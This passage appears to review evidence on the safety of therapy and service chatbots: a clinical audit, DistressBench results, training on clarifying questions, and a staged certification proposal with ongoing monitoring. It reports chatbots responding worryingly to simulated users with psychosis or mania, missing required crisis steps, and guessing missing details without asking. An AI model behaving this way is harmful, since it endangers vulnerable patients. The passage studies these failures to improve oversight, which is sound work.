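Their case is mostly conceptual, and the patient with the cartel is hypothetical. They also cite proofs that language models must sometimes produce falsehoods, but these give little indication of how often a model will reply badly to a patient. The clinical audit and DistressBench provide some empirical support. In the audit, chatbots behaved most worryingly with simulated users who had psychosis or mania. In DistressBench, models that had recognised a crisis still missed a specified step in about a third of conversations.

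The booking model learned from about 200 examples to handle customers who asked for unavailable services, and the therapy model improved with patients it had not trained on. Both results show that a learned response can carry over to new cases, though these came from the same simulators as the training data. Performance improved much less on incomplete messages, where the assistant has to work out what to ask. Models that received requests in pieces often guessed the missing details, so asking for them doesn't come automatically. A direct test would give models identical opening messages from two users who need different help, and check whether training the models to ask first improves the outcome for both users.

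Garcia and colleagues propose managing the remaining risk through what they call dynamic contextual certification. Developers would release a psychiatric chatbot in stages, for particular settings, and pull it back if problems appeared. Someone would have to keep monitoring how patients respond after release, which a single test before launch can't measure.
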